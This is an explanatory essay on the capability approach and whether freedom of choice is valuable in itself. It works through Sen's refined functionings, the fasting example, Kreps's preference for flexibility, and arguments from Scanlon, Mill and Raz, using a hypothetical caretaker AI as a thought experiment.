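# The capability approach and the intrinsic value of choosing for oneself

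## Functionings, capabilities, well-being and agency

The capability approach is a framework for judging how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version. Both treat freedom of choice as central. One way to test how much that freedom is worth is to ask whether you would be worse off if an AI or a human guardian reliably gave you a good life but left you no say in it.

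Human versions of the case are common. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, describes a woman who lives in a nice house, with plenty to eat and good clothes, but who may not be free to decide how to dress or to invite anyone home for a meal. She has access to good things but no control over them, and she may lose even that access when her husband dies. An AI version can remove the risk of losing access. In this version, the caretaker case, the AI never lets the food or clothes run out, but the person in its care (the ward) has no choice among alternatives.

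### Why income and utility mislead

Economists have mostly measured advantage by income and the goods it buys, or by utility, which may mean pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or whatever a person's choices reveal. Sen rejected both measures. To show why, Sen (1979) imagines in *Equality of What?* a disabled person, A, and a "pleasure-wizard", B, who gets much enjoyment out of very little.

If A and B have the same income, they are equal by that measure, but A cannot get around as B can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) adds, in its version of the example, that A has to spend a good part of the money on a wheelchair just to move around, and so has less left for everything else.

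Utility reflects what goods do for people, but maximising the sum of utility can add to a person's disadvantage. In Sen's example, A, who is disabled, gets half as much utility as B from any given income. Suppose, for illustration, that B's utility is the square root of income, A's is half of that, and there are 100 units to divide. The sum is largest when B gets 80 and A gets 20, so A has a quarter of B's income on top of the original disadvantage. Sen does not claim that disabled people always get less utility from an extra unit of money, only that when they do, maximising the sum makes their position worse.

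Equalising total utility instead would favour A, but only if A is less happy than B. Sen supposes that A is exactly as happy as B, because A is cheerful by nature, expects little, or accepts the disability as a just penalty for misdeeds in a past life. A then has no claim on grounds of utility either, but still cannot get about. Sen argues that utility leaves out any notion of the basic things a person is able to do.

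The contented A matters a good deal for the caretaker case, because a ward too may be perfectly content, and may long ago have stopped wanting a say. Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, argues that people with little hope learn to want little, so their satisfied desires are poor evidence that they are doing well. Sen would give the ward's contentment some weight, because he thinks happiness is worth having, but he would not take it as proof that the ward is doing well.

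Sen held from the start that the point applies to ordinary people as well as unusual cases, since needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size. Some evidence for this comes from work by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi, described by Robeyns (2017) in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, which used a Chilean household survey to compare income with shortfalls in health, schooling and child nutrition. Income by itself was not a significant determinant of those shortfalls. Its effect was far from linear and depended on other features of the person, the household and the region.

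### Functionings and capability sets

Sen's alternative begins with *functionings*, the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished, moving around freely, or taking part in the life of a community. Goods are means to functionings, and people differ in how much functioning they can get from the same good. Capability theorists call turning goods into functionings *conversion*, and their stock example is a bicycle. A bicycle gives mobility to someone who learned to ride as a child, but very little to someone who never learned, to a woman whose society does not let women cycle, or to anyone who lives where there are no decent roads.

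A few symbols make the structure clearer. Let *x* stand for a bundle of resources and *f* for a way of using them. The result is a functioning vector,

*b* = *f*(*x*),

which is simply a list with one entry for each functioning: how well nourished the person is, how mobile, and so on. Sen's lectures on the standard of living contain a case that shows why *x* alone tells so little. One poor man buys and eats more food than another, but has a higher metabolic rate and a parasitic disease, and ends up the more undernourished of the two. He has more *x* and, in the entry for nourishment, less *b*.

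Now let *X* be all the bundles of resources within a person's reach and *F* all the ways of using them that are open to that person, given their body, their society and their surroundings. The *capability set* is everything they could achieve:

*Q* = { *f*(*x*) : *f* in *F*, *x* in *X* }.

The person lives out one member of *Q*. The other members are lives they could have had.

Each member of a capability set is a whole combination of functionings. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a poor single parent in a society without decent social provision, who can either hold a job that feeds the family or stay at home and look after the children properly, but not both. If 1 means achieving a functioning and 0 means missing it, with the job first and the care second, the set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (1, 1). Someone who checked each opportunity separately would miss the problem,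 because the parent can do either one.

Being permitted to do something is also not enough to put it in *Q*. If a citizen has every legal right to vote but her polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport, voting is not in her capability set.

A set of options is also not better merely because it is larger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* reports Sen's view that ridding an area of malaria enhances residents' capability, although it doesn't increase their number of options, since they can no longer live in a malarial area. A tenth brand of washing powder, by contrast, adds an option but hardly any freedom. Someone who thinks the ward has lost something therefore needs to argue that the missing options were worth having, not just that there are fewer options.

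In these terms, the caretaker case compares two people. The first has many good lives in *Q* and picks one of them, *b*\*. The second has a caretaker who delivers the same *b*\* and closes off the rest, so that *Q* = {*b*\*}. The two have identical functionings, and we can suppose that they also have identical incomes and feel equally happy. Measures of income and utility then show no difference between them. The capability approach can at least describe the difference, but whether it leaves the second person worse off depends on what "worse off" means.

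### Four ways of being worse off

Sen's *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, proposed two ways of looking at a person, neither reducible to the other. Well-being concerns how well someone's own life goes. Agency concerns how far they advance the goals they have reason to pursue, whatever those goals are. The two can conflict. A person who gives their life in a successful fight for a cause achieves a great deal as an agent but suffers a great loss of well-being.

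Sen combines this distinction with a second one, between what a person achieves and what they are free to achieve. This gives four separate measures, and the caretaker affects them differently.

| Measure | Example | In the caretaker case |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being achievement: how well the person's own life goes | Being well nourished and in good health | No change, unless choosing is itself part of a life going well |
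| Well-being freedom: the good lives within the person's reach | Being able both to hold a job and to care for one's children | Falls, since only one life remains |
| Agency achievement: how far the person's goals come about | Winning a campaign at great personal cost | Depends on whether the caretaker serves those goals |
| Agency freedom: the freedom to choose and pursue such goals | Being free to give up a promising career to fight for global justice | Falls, since the caretaker decides |

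The ward has less freedom on both measures, because the ward has lost options worth having. But that loss was already part of the description of the case. A critic of the caretaker who points only to it has not yet given a reason to think that the ward's life goes less well.

The caretaker can even improve a person's well-being while reducing her agency. If the person with the promising career leaves it to campaign for global justice, she gives up a steady income, travels to some of the most dangerous places on earth, and is worse off in well-being by her own reckoning. She still values the freedom to do it. A caretaker that kept her safely in her job would raise her well-being achievement but take away something she cares about more. An objection to that caretaker may be right, but it concerns agency and does not show that losing a choice is bad for the person who loses it.

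Agency achievement is the least settled of the four. Many people have goals outside their own lives, such as ending a war in another country, and a caretaker that sees only to a ward's food and health does nothing to achieve them. If the caretaker also ended a war that the ward wanted to end, Sen is willing to count that as a success for the ward's agency. Keleher thinks this is a mistake, because the ward played no part in ending the war.

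That leaves well-being achievement, which is what the real dispute is about. The ambitious claim is that taking away a person's alternatives makes her life go worse, even when she would have chosen exactly what she got. This is much stronger than the claim that freedom is good, but the two are easy to confuse because "she is worse off" can mean either.

Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten central capabilities, from life and bodily health to play and control over one's environment, and holds that a society falls short of full justice unless it guarantees all ten to every citizen up to some threshold. Sen declines to fix a list, because he thinks the people concerned should settle it by public reasoning. One of Nussbaum's ten is practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and to reflect critically on the plan of one's own life. Choice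 is also part of her idea of functioning in general. Crocker, in *Functioning and Capability*, reads her as holding that a process with no choosing in it, like a sleeper's digestion, is less than human. She does not use Sen's distinction between well-being and agency, and Keleher reports two reasons for this. Nussbaum thinks the contrast between capability and functioning already captures everything important in the distinction, and she fears that the word "well-being", with its utilitarian past, will suggest a passive state of satisfaction. On her view, the ward has a strong complaint of justice however good the food is, because a society that neglects one central capability to promote the others has shortchanged its citizens. But Nussbaum explains in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) that her theory of justice does not offer a comprehensive assessment of the quality of life. One could accept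 all of it, call the caretaker's arrangement unjust, and still not know whether the ward's life goes worse on the whole.

### Value in itself and value as a means

Almost everyone accepts that choice is useful. People who choose for themselves often end up with things that suit them better. If that were the only reason to value choice, a good enough caretaker would make it redundant. Philosophers call this *instrumental* value, which a thing has because of what it leads to. A thing has *intrinsic* value if it is worth having apart from anything it leads to. Money is the standard example of something with instrumental value, and the capability approach treats economic growth the same way.

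Sen offers a rough test for distinguishing what is valuable in itself from what is valuable only as a means. He states it for the standard of living, the part of well-being that comes from the nature of one's own life, but it also applies to well-being as a whole. If improving one thing while holding everything else the same raises the standard of living, that thing is valuable in itself. For instance, if the standard of living consisted only of pleasure, a high income, good health and a friendly bank manager would all fail the test, because each could make a difference only through the pleasure it brought.

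The caretaker case applies this test to choice. We hold the functionings at *b*\*, shrink the capability set until it contains nothing else, and ask whether the life has become worse. The word "reliably" matters because real guardians make mistakes, lose interest and die, and a ward who could choose would have some protection against all of that. These are good instrumental reasons for wanting a choice, but a caretaker that never fails removes them. If the ward is still worse off in well-being, choice must have had value of its own.

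Sen saw a difficulty with the test, which assumes that one can remove the alternatives without changing the functionings. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be in the same nutritional state, but only the first has chosen not to eat. If that choice is part of what the person who fasts is doing, the caretaker cannot deliver the same *b*\*.

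## Refined functionings: choosing as part of what is achieved

In the lectures that contain this test, Sen also asks whether to judge a person's standard of living by what she achieves or by what she is able to achieve. He thinks judging it by achievements is mostly right but "not fully right", and he explains why with a short argument about losing options.

### Losing options one would not have taken

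Suppose someone can live in any of four styles, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. Then B, C and D become unavailable, leaving only A. Sen says it is "not absurd" to think she has lost something, even though one could say her standard of living is unchanged because she would choose A anyway.

Each part of the set-up rules out a simpler explanation of the loss. A stays available, so she has not lost the life she picked. She would still pick it, so she is not stuck in A while longing for B. And Sen places the loss in her standard of living, which for him is part of her well-being, so he is claiming more than that she has become less free. Some people would deny that she is less free at all, on the ground that losing options makes no real difference to someone's freedom unless it changes what she chooses. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, rejects this as a non sequitur, because how much freedom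 a person has is a separate question from how much that freedom matters to her well-being.

Standard economics has a clear answer to the second question. The bundles of goods that a consumer can afford make up her budget set, and economists usually value that set only by the bundle she chooses from it. If every other bundle vanished, she would count as exactly as well off as before. Sen's name for valuing a set by just one of its elements is *elementary evaluation*. In the version that the economist Erik Schokkaert, in *The capabilities approach*, sets out, the element is the best one:

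*V*(*S*) = the highest value *v*(*x*) of any *x* in *S*.

Let A be worth 10, B 8, C 5 and D 1. The full set and {A} then both have a value of 10. Removing only A from the full set would lower its value to 8. So elementary evaluation gives some weight to what people are able to do, but an option counts only if it is the best in the set.

Valuing the set by the chosen element gives the same answer here if A is also the best option for her. The two versions give different answers when people choose against their own well-being, as the campaigner for global justice did.

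Sen's claim is modest, since a view can be false without being absurd. Someone who believes in elementary evaluation can accept the set-up and still deny that there is a loss. To change her mind, Sen would have to persuade her that freedom is part of the standard of living, which is very nearly his conclusion. He is just as careful elsewhere. In *Freedom of Choice* he writes that removing the unchosen options reduces a person's advantage *if* the freedom to choose matters intrinsically. In *The Concept of Development*, Sen (1988) holds only that two people with otherwise identical achievements "may not" be equally well off when one of them has no alternative. The version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is bolder, since it treats having valuable options as significant whether or not people take them up.

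People often stop wanting A once it is the only option. Sen gives the example of choosing to read *The Times* when he could read any newspaper or none. If the government forbade him to read anything else, he might prefer some other paper, or, if he could not have that, perhaps no paper at all. He has lost something, but his case does not support the removal argument, because he no longer wants the remaining option.

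### Two ways to record the loss

If there is a loss, Sen suggests two ways of recording it. One is to give some value to the options the person did not take. Her standard of living then depends mostly on A, but also a little on B, C and D. If A is worth 10 to her and the other three together are worth 2 as options, the total falls from 12 to 10 when those three disappear.

How much an option adds presumably depends on how good it is. Sen notes that if *x* is better than *y*, someone who can choose between *x* and *z* is better placed than someone who can choose between *y* and *z*. By the same reasoning, losing B would leave the person in his example worse off than losing D, a life she would hardly want.

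The other way, which Sen finds "perhaps more illuminating", is to describe the achievement itself more fully. Choosing A when B is available is then a different functioning from choosing A when B is not. Sen calls a functioning described this way a *refined functioning* and writes *x*/*S* for choosing *x* from the set *S*. Later theorists similarly write the pair (*x*, *S*). The person in the example starts with A/{A, B, C, D} and ends up with A/{A}.

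This undermines the idea that she still has what she would have chosen. She still has plain A, but when she lost the other three options, she also lost A/{A, B, C, D}.

Sen can then even accept a kind of elementary evaluation, in which a person's capability set is valued by the one element she chose. He thinks this makes good sense once the description of that element includes what she could have chosen instead. He objects to the economists' version because their description leaves those alternatives out.

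Relabelling a functioning does not make it more valuable, though. A/*S* and A/*T* are different refined functionings whenever *S* and *T* differ, even if the only difference is a tenth brand of washing powder. Sen's discussion of rationality shows a similar limit of the notation. Economists commonly require that if someone picks *x* from a set, and *x* is still there when the set gets smaller, she should pick *x* again. The newspaper reader violates this requirement. The refined notation removes the violation, but only because *x*/*S* never reappears in a smaller set, so that the requirement, in Sen's words, "demands nothing at all". In the same way, even someone who thinks the loss of B, C and D is unimportant can describe it as a change of functioning.

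Sen regards the difference between his ways of bringing in freedom as largely one of form, and the arithmetic supports this. If plain A is worth 10 and the options are worth 2, removing the options is a loss of 2. Valuing the refined functioning at 12 before the removal and 10 after it gives the same loss. Using both methods at once counts the options twice, giving 14 (12 for the refined functioning plus 2 for the options) instead of 12.

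*The Concept of Development* contains a neat way to avoid this. Sen makes well-being depend on both the achieved functionings and the capability set, which we can write as

*W*(*b*, *Q*),

and he leaves choosing off the list of functionings. The vector *b* then covers only nourishment, mobility and so on, and any value that choice has comes in through *Q*. *W* does not have to be a simple sum, either. The option of eating may matter a great deal to someone who is going without food for religious reasons, and much less to someone who is already having lunch.

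### Fasting and starving

Sen's main example contrasts a religious man who fasts with a woman who starves because she is very poor. The two are equally undernourished, but only the man is fasting, because a person can fast only if they could have eaten. The option to eat matters to him even though he doesn't use it. He may prefer fasting to eating normally, but have no wish to starve for lack of food. If the food disappeared, he could no longer choose to go without it.

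The example is convincing, but it doesn't settle the matter because the two people differ in too many ways. The woman would eat if she could, so she isn't getting what she wants, whereas the person in the removal argument is. The man has a purpose, and his hunger means something to him and to others who share his faith. He can also stop if he starts to feel ill. Any of these facts could explain why he is better off, even if an option he never uses has no value. To see what the option adds, we need to make the woman more like him, one step at a time.

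Suppose that she shares his religion, that today is a fast day, and that she would have gone without food even if her kitchen had been full. Her case then has the same structure as the removal argument, because she gets exactly what she would have chosen. This change in her motive already removes much of the contrast between her and him.

Her hunger may still mean less to her. She knows there is nothing to eat, so she cannot give up a meal, and she may feel that the day does not really count. We can remove this difference by supposing that she doesn't know the food is gone. She believes there is bread in the cupboard, but someone took it this morning. She is tempted, decides to leave the cupboard shut, and goes back to her prayers, just as the man does. The only difference is that she would have found the cupboard empty if she had opened it.

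The remaining difference is that he could eat if he fell ill, and she could not. This is a good reason to want food in the house, but it is an instrumental one, because the food protects against illness or a change of mind. We can set this difference aside by supposing that neither of them falls ill or wavers, and that neither ever would have, so that his being able to eat makes no difference to how the day goes. We cannot do this by having a neighbour stand ready with a loaf, since the woman would then have the option of eating too.

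The only remaining difference between them is what is in the cupboard. On Sen's account the man is still fasting and the woman is not, and if refined functionings have value of their own, his day may have gone slightly better than hers. Some people will accept that, but they may be reacting to her mistake, since many of us think it bad to be wrong about something important in our own lives even if we never find out. If we correct her mistake, her hunger again means something different from his. It is surprisingly hard to construct a version in which their options are the only important difference.

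The example therefore gives good reason to think that a person's options can be part of what she is doing, but it is much weaker evidence that they add anything to her well-being beyond what her motive, the meaning of her act and her power to stop contribute.

Fasting also consists partly in refusing something, as do turning down a bribe and keeping a vow of poverty when one could be rich. Nobody can do these things without an alternative to refuse. Being free of malaria is different, because it is no better when one could have had malaria. If A is the life of a monk, losing B, C and D may take away much of what made it that life, but the comparison with fasting gives us little reason to think the same if A is mainly a matter of good health and enough to eat. We can use the *x*/*S* notation to describe every functioning in terms of its alternatives, but the fasting example suggests that those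 alternatives are valuable only for some functionings.

### Choosing as something a person does

Sen has a more general reason for thinking that alternatives matter. Choosing is itself something that people do, so it may belong on the list of functionings. He cites Aristotle, who held that other animals act voluntarily but do not choose. If choosing is a valuable functioning, then someone whose options shrink to one loses a functioning, whether she leads a life of health and plenty or a life like the monk's.

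It also complicates the idea of a capability set. If choosing is one of the functionings that *Q* covers, then what a person can achieve depends partly on her alternatives, and so on *Q* itself. Sen describes this as a two-way relationship between functionings and capabilities. This may seem to lead to a regress, because once we have refined the functionings, we can ask which refined functionings were open to her, refine them again in light of the answer, and so on without end.

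In the ordinary case the regress is harmless. Let *Q* = {A, B}. The refined functionings open to her are then A/*Q* and B/*Q*, which form the set *Q*′. If she chooses A, then after a second round of refinement we describe her as having chosen A/*Q* from *Q*′. But we could have worked out *Q*′ from *Q*, so the second round adds no information. Sen makes much the same point informally when he observes that once we have described the functionings richly enough, we have already taken the alternatives into account.

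A second round of refinement matters when people can change their own options. A novice who takes a binding vow chooses A/{A}, though she could have had A/{A, B} by living in the convent without the vow. A woman whose family locks her in the same convent also ends up with A/{A}, but she never had the alternative. The second round distinguishes these two lives, which the first does not. A third would matter only if the novice also had some say over whether she could bind herself.

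Choosing and having alternatives usually go together, but they may not be the same thing. Sen treats the difference between listing choosing as a functioning and writing *x*/*S* as largely formal. The woman with the empty cupboard, however, made a decision and resisted temptation without having the alternative she thought she had. She missed out if having real alternatives matters, but not if what matters is the activity of deciding.

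Someone who goes from four possible lives to two still has a choice to make, and may find it just as absorbing, although she has lost two lives she might have led. Anyone who thinks choice is valuable in itself has to say whether the value lies in the activity of choosing or in having the options, and rival explanations of the loss give different answers.

### Why the capability set is not enough

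Besides achieving the same thing with different options, people can achieve different things with the same options, which is a problem for anyone who looks only at capability sets. Capability theorists often present the set as more informative than achievements because it takes account of freedom and includes the life the person leads. The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2006), in *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings*, disputes the claim that the set contains at least as much information as her achievements do. The set includes the life she leads but does not show which of the available lives it is. We can see this by adding an ordinary diner to Sen's example.

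| Person | What the person achieves | What the person could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Destitute starver | Hunger | Hunger |
| Religious faster | Hunger | Hunger or a meal |
| Ordinary diner | A meal | Hunger or a meal |

Achievements alone don't distinguish the starver from the faster, and capability sets alone don't distinguish the faster from the diner, so we need both to tell all three apart. Fleurbaey concludes that an interest in freedom and an interest in full information both favour refined functionings, by which he means the pair of achieved functionings and capabilities. Basu and López-Calva (2002), in *Functionings and Capabilities*, agree that we need to know at least the set a person was free to choose from and the element she achieved. They allow that for simplicity we may sometimes have to make do with one or the other.

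Fleurbaey also argues that achievements matter for their own sake in judging how a society is doing. Schokkaert explains the idea with a case in which the person with more freedom achieves less. Suppose, for illustration, that health and schooling are each scored out of 10. Rosa can reach (8, 8), (5, 5) or (3, 3), and ends up at (3, 3). Karl can reach only (5, 5) or (3, 3), and ends up at (5, 5). Rosa has all of Karl's options and a better one, but Karl is healthier and has had more schooling.

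If we say Rosa is better off because her set is better, we hold her entirely responsible for where she ended up. Schokkaert thinks this can be very harsh, because people's ability to make decisions is limited. It gets harsher with age, since people's options in old age depend heavily on what they decided when they were young. According to Schokkaert, Sen's answer is to count only what a person has "the actual ability to achieve". If Rosa's upbringing left her unable to plan for the life at (8, 8), perhaps that life was never in her set. That seems fair to Rosa, but it means we cannot say how free someone is until we know a great deal about how they make decisions.

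Capability sets are hard to observe because they include options that nobody takes up, and researchers have to work out what would have happened if someone had. Other people's choices make this harder. Schokkaert describes an objection from Kaushik Basu that starts with two people who trade a fixed stock of two goods. Each can afford bundles that are available only if the other makes the right trade, so each person's options depend on what the other does.

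Schokkaert thinks that refined functionings are more promising in both respects. We can see what people achieve, and there are often clues to whether they had a choice, such as whether there is food in the house. These can be enough for a rough refinement such as "ate very little, by choice", which leaves out most of the alternatives. *x*/*S* in Sen's strict sense is harder to use because it requires us to know everything in *S*, as is Fleurbaey's pair, which requires us to know the whole capability set.

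Researchers have made some progress in asking people directly what they are able to do. Schokkaert describes a questionnaire by Anand and colleagues with over 60 indicators of this across different areas of life. Researchers have used it in national surveys in the UK and Argentina.

### How the outcome came about

Even a complete account of what someone achieved and what else she could have achieved may leave something out. Basu and López-Calva mention a man who stays in Poland instead of going to Florida. He may have chosen to stay, lacked the money to go, or been denied a visa by the United States. In the last two cases the account is the same, because he is in Poland and could not have gone to Florida. It leaves out that someone turned him down when he was denied the visa, but not when he lacked the money.

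Two broader terms from Sen's later work can capture this. A *culmination outcome* is the end result alone, such as the man's being in Poland. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes how the result came about, which may cover who made the decision, how they made it, and what the alternatives were. Schokkaert treats refined functionings and comprehensive outcomes as the same approach, because both include the alternatives or the process of choice in the description of what a person achieves. However, a comprehensive outcome can include more than *x*/*S* does, and the difference matters when someone else interferes.

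Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, describes Natasha, who would like to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians force her to stay at home, they violate her freedom. Sen thinks they also violate it if they order her to go out, even though she would have gone anyway. The culmination outcome is the same whether she freely chooses to go out or is forced to, but by forcing her the guardians violate the process aspect of her freedom, which concerns whether she decides without being forced.

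If nobody orders Natasha to do anything, but a burst pipe floods her flat and she cannot stay in, she again has only one option, and it is the one she wanted. The *x*/*S* notation describes the flood and the order in the same way, since in both cases she goes out when going out is all she can do. Most people would probably find the order much worse. If so, they object mainly to the guardians pushing Natasha around, not to her losing the option of an evening at home.

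In Sen's argument about A, B, C and D, options become unavailable, but he does not say why. The flood is therefore a better test of the argument than the order. If Natasha already had her coat on when the pipe burst, it is hard to say how her evening has gone any worse.

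## Why choosing might matter in itself, and rival explanations

The burst pipe example suggests that losing an option can leave a person no worse off. Losing three of the four lives open to you is harder to dismiss, even if you were always going to live the fourth. But even if this is a real loss, it doesn't follow that choice is valuable in itself. There are many other reasons to mind the loss, and a good enough caretaker could remove most of them.

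### Choice as a means

People often want alternatives because they don't know what they will want later. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps 1979) gave this idea a mathematical form that economists still use. Kreps considers someone who picks a set of options now and one option from that set later, like a diner who books a restaurant today and reads the menu tomorrow. He assumes that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets. Unlike elementary evaluation, his approach allows that two options together may be better than either alone.

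If we add probabilities, we can write the value of a set as

*V*(*S*) = the sum, over all the tastes *t* she might turn out to have, of *p*(*t*) × the highest *u*(*x*, *t*) of any *x* in *S*,

where *p*(*t*) is the chance that she will have tastes *t*, and *u*(*x*, *t*) is how good *x* would then be for her. Suppose she is equally likely to end up liking quiet or liking company. Life A is worth 10 to her if she likes quiet and 6 if she likes company, while B is worth 4 and 9. On average {A} is worth 8, {B} is worth 6.5, and {A, B} is worth 9.5. Having B available adds 1.5, although A is the better bet and there is an even chance that she will never want B.

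If she is certain to like quiet, {A} and {A, B} are both worth 10. But even when her tastes are uncertain, she may not need to choose for herself. A caretaker who waits to learn her tastes and then gives her the better life provides 9.5 on average without her choosing anything.

Kreps also proved a result in the other direction. He adds one more condition, that if adding some options to a set makes it no better, adding them to a larger set that contains it makes that set no better either. Anyone whose ranking of sets meets both conditions behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes, but she need not be unsure. Someone who knew her tastes perfectly but liked every extra option for its own sake would meet both conditions too. So we can't tell from a person's preference for larger sets whether she values choice as a means or for itself.

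A person may be uncertain about more than the tastes she can list, and may want to keep options open because something may happen that she cannot now imagine. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, take up Kreps's later suggestion that the model also covers such unforeseen contingencies. The caretaker would have to cope with these as well.

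Choosing can also teach people about themselves. Someone who has never picked her own work may not know whether she likes working alone, and she may learn more from a bad choice than from a good one. This reason for valuing choice no longer applies once she has nothing left to learn, or once someone else can tell her. Other people learn from her choices too. Intropi (2025), in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, points out that we have more reason to think someone who exercises endorses exercising if she could have spent the day in bed watching television. But, as Intropi says, this is useful to the observer, such as a government that wants to know how its citizens are doing, and need not benefit her.

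The political philosopher Ian Carter makes a more general argument from our ignorance. Philosophers distinguish the *specific* value of a freedom, which it has as the freedom to do a particular thing, from its *non-specific* value, which, as Garnett explains, it has simply as freedom. Carter thinks freedom has both. Because we can't foresee what we will want or which options will be useful, we have reason to want more freedom without being able to say what we want to be free to do. People keep savings for the same reason, often without planning to buy anything in particular.

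In *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), an interview with Annalisa Costella, Carter argues that we should measure how much freedom a person has without judging the worth of what she is free to do. If we counted only valuable options, or weighted options by their value, we would be measuring those other values rather than freedom. On this view, Sen's tenth brand of washing powder adds to a person's freedom, if only slightly. In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014), Carter recommends this way of measuring freedom to capability theorists because he thinks they cannot fully rid their approach of paternalism without it.

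Something can be "valuable as such" without being "valuable in itself", as the comparison with savings shows. Money is useful whatever one ends up buying, but it is still only a means. To the extent that Carter's case rests on people's ignorance of which options they will need, non-specific value is also instrumental, and it would disappear for someone who knew exactly which ones she would need. Carter also cites the joy of a prisoner on suddenly being released, which does look like a love of freedom as such. But prisoners also get back their friends, their beds and the open air, so it is hard to know how much of the joy comes from freedom.

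Choice can also cause well-being in a way that has nothing to do with ignorance. On *hybrid* accounts of well-being, a good thing improves someone's life only if she endorses it, meaning roughly that she is wholehearted about it. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that people are unlikely to endorse what they are forced to do. Intropi gives the example of a flight attendant who would happily exercise twice a week for her own good, but exercises three times a week because the airline will take her off flights if she gains weight. The threat keeps her from being wholehearted about something she would otherwise have been glad to do.

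As Olsaretti accepts, this is an empirical generalisation, and it has exceptions. Few people stop wanting to be well nourished just because they have no alternative. Intropi also considers a man at a family Christmas who believes he can leave, though someone has locked the doors. The man endorses the party as much as he would if the doors were unlocked. Intropi replies that people usually know what they are free to do, and that a liberal state shouldn't deceive them. The second reply gives a reason not to lock the doors in secret, but it doesn't show that locking them made the man's Christmas worse.

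### Expressing oneself by choosing

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks people have reasons to want a choice that go beyond getting what they like. *The Significance of Choice* (Scanlon, 1986) begins with the ordinary reason, which he calls *predictive* value. What I pick from a restaurant menu is a good guide to what I will enjoy, though a worse one if I am drunk or showing off my French. The value of choosing for myself also depends on how good the alternatives to it are. If my friends know the cuisine and I don't, I may eat better if they order.

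Scanlon illustrates a different kind of value, *demonstrative* value, with his wife's anniversary present. She would be better at picking something she likes, but he wants to choose it himself so that it reflects his feelings about her, his memory of what she enjoys, and some imagination. He also wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, although a decorator or a talented graduate student might do it better. He feels this more strongly about choosing his career and how to live.

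A perfect provider can copy some of this. If it knows Scanlon's taste exactly, it can find the same vase he would have found. But he won't have spent an afternoon looking for it, which was a large part of what he wanted to give. So demonstrative value depends on whether the thing chosen can express someone's care, skill or judgement, which an antibiotic can't. Sometimes people prefer not to express anything. If a friend and a stranger are up for the same job, Scanlon would rather someone else decided, so that nobody reads the result as his verdict on the friend.

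*Symbolic* value comes from how others would see a person who had no choice. Where adults normally decide something for themselves unless they are incompetent, not being allowed to decide marks someone as less competent. Scanlon might therefore order his own dinner, even if he would eat better by letting someone else order, to avoid showing that he knows little about food. This reason would disappear if nobody decided such things for themselves. Scanlon thinks it also weakens when a law restricts everyone because everyone is prone to the same mistake, since the law then doesn't single out any group as inferior.

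Scanlon concludes that people reasonably attach "intrinsic significance" to having outcomes depend on their choices. He uses this conclusion in a theory of what people can demand of their institutions, and he says the demand for choice is quite independent of the demand to promote welfare. So we can't simply add his conclusion to a theory of well-being. Someone might be living very well and still have a just complaint about a caretaker for symbolic reasons, as with Nussbaum's complaint of justice.

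Credit for one's achievements is closely related to demonstrative value. If doing something difficult is part of a good life, a climber who reaches a summit has something a passenger who arrives by helicopter lacks. Scanlon holds that people can take pride in what they accomplish even if their perseverance was due to a fortunate upbringing, because the accomplishment reflects qualities they really have.

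Credit, however, depends on what the climber does, and much less on what else she could have done. If a rockfall has blocked the path down behind her and she never looks back, she gets as much credit for the climb as she would have if the path were clear. Also, most of what a caretaker would supply is not something people get credit for having. For example, nobody gets credit for being free of malaria, except perhaps the people who drained the swamp where it spread.

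### Three arguments that choosing is good in itself

John Stuart Mill gave both kinds of argument. In *On Liberty* (1859), he compares ways of life to clothes. A man can't get a coat or shoes to fit him unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. This is an instrumental argument for having many options, and it works only when no one can fit a life to the person, so it doesn't apply to people whose lives are made to measure by the caretaker.

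Mill's other argument is more ambitious, and we can set it out like this:

1. It is part of a person's good to use her distinctively human faculties, such as judgement, foresight and self-control.
2. She uses them fully only if she chooses her own plan of life.
3. So if other people choose her plan for her, she lacks part of her good.

Mill saw that this applies even when others choose well. He accepted that someone might be guided onto a good path and kept out of harm's way without using her judgement, but he asked what she would then be worth as a human being.

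Premise 2 seems too strong. A surgeon's family might decide where she lives, whom she marries and what she does on Sundays, but at work she would still have to observe, predict, decide, and stick to her decision when it gets difficult. It is hard to believe that her faculties would be idle. Mill could reply that a person's desires and impulses also need developing, and that operating on other people doesn't develop them. A surgeon who has never asked herself what she wants has left much of herself undeveloped, but I think this is a smaller loss than the one Mill describes.

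Being worth more is also different from being better off. We may admire someone for her judgement without thinking that it is good *for her*, just as we may admire a person who dies for a cause. Mill evidently thought individuality made people both worth more and better off, since he called the chapter "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". But a critic can accept everything he says about worth and still deny that individuality is an element of well-being.

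Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), connects choice more directly to how a life goes. The philosopher Ben Colburn describes Raz's notion of autonomy as an ideal of self-creation, on which a person is part author of her own life. The argument is roughly:

1. It is good for a person to be part author of her life.
2. She can be part author only if she has an adequate range of worthwhile options and makes up her own mind among them.
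3. So having and using such a range is part of living well, and more than a way of getting something else.

Raz supports premise 2 with the example of a man who has fallen into a pit. The man has enough food and is in no pain, and he can choose whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but these choices give him little say in how his life goes. He needs options that are varied and worthwhile, and a long list of options may be neither. Raz's standard is also a threshold. Someone with four good lives open to her may lose one and still have an adequate range, in which case she has lost nothing that matters to her autonomy. If she lost three, she would certainly have lost something that matters to it.

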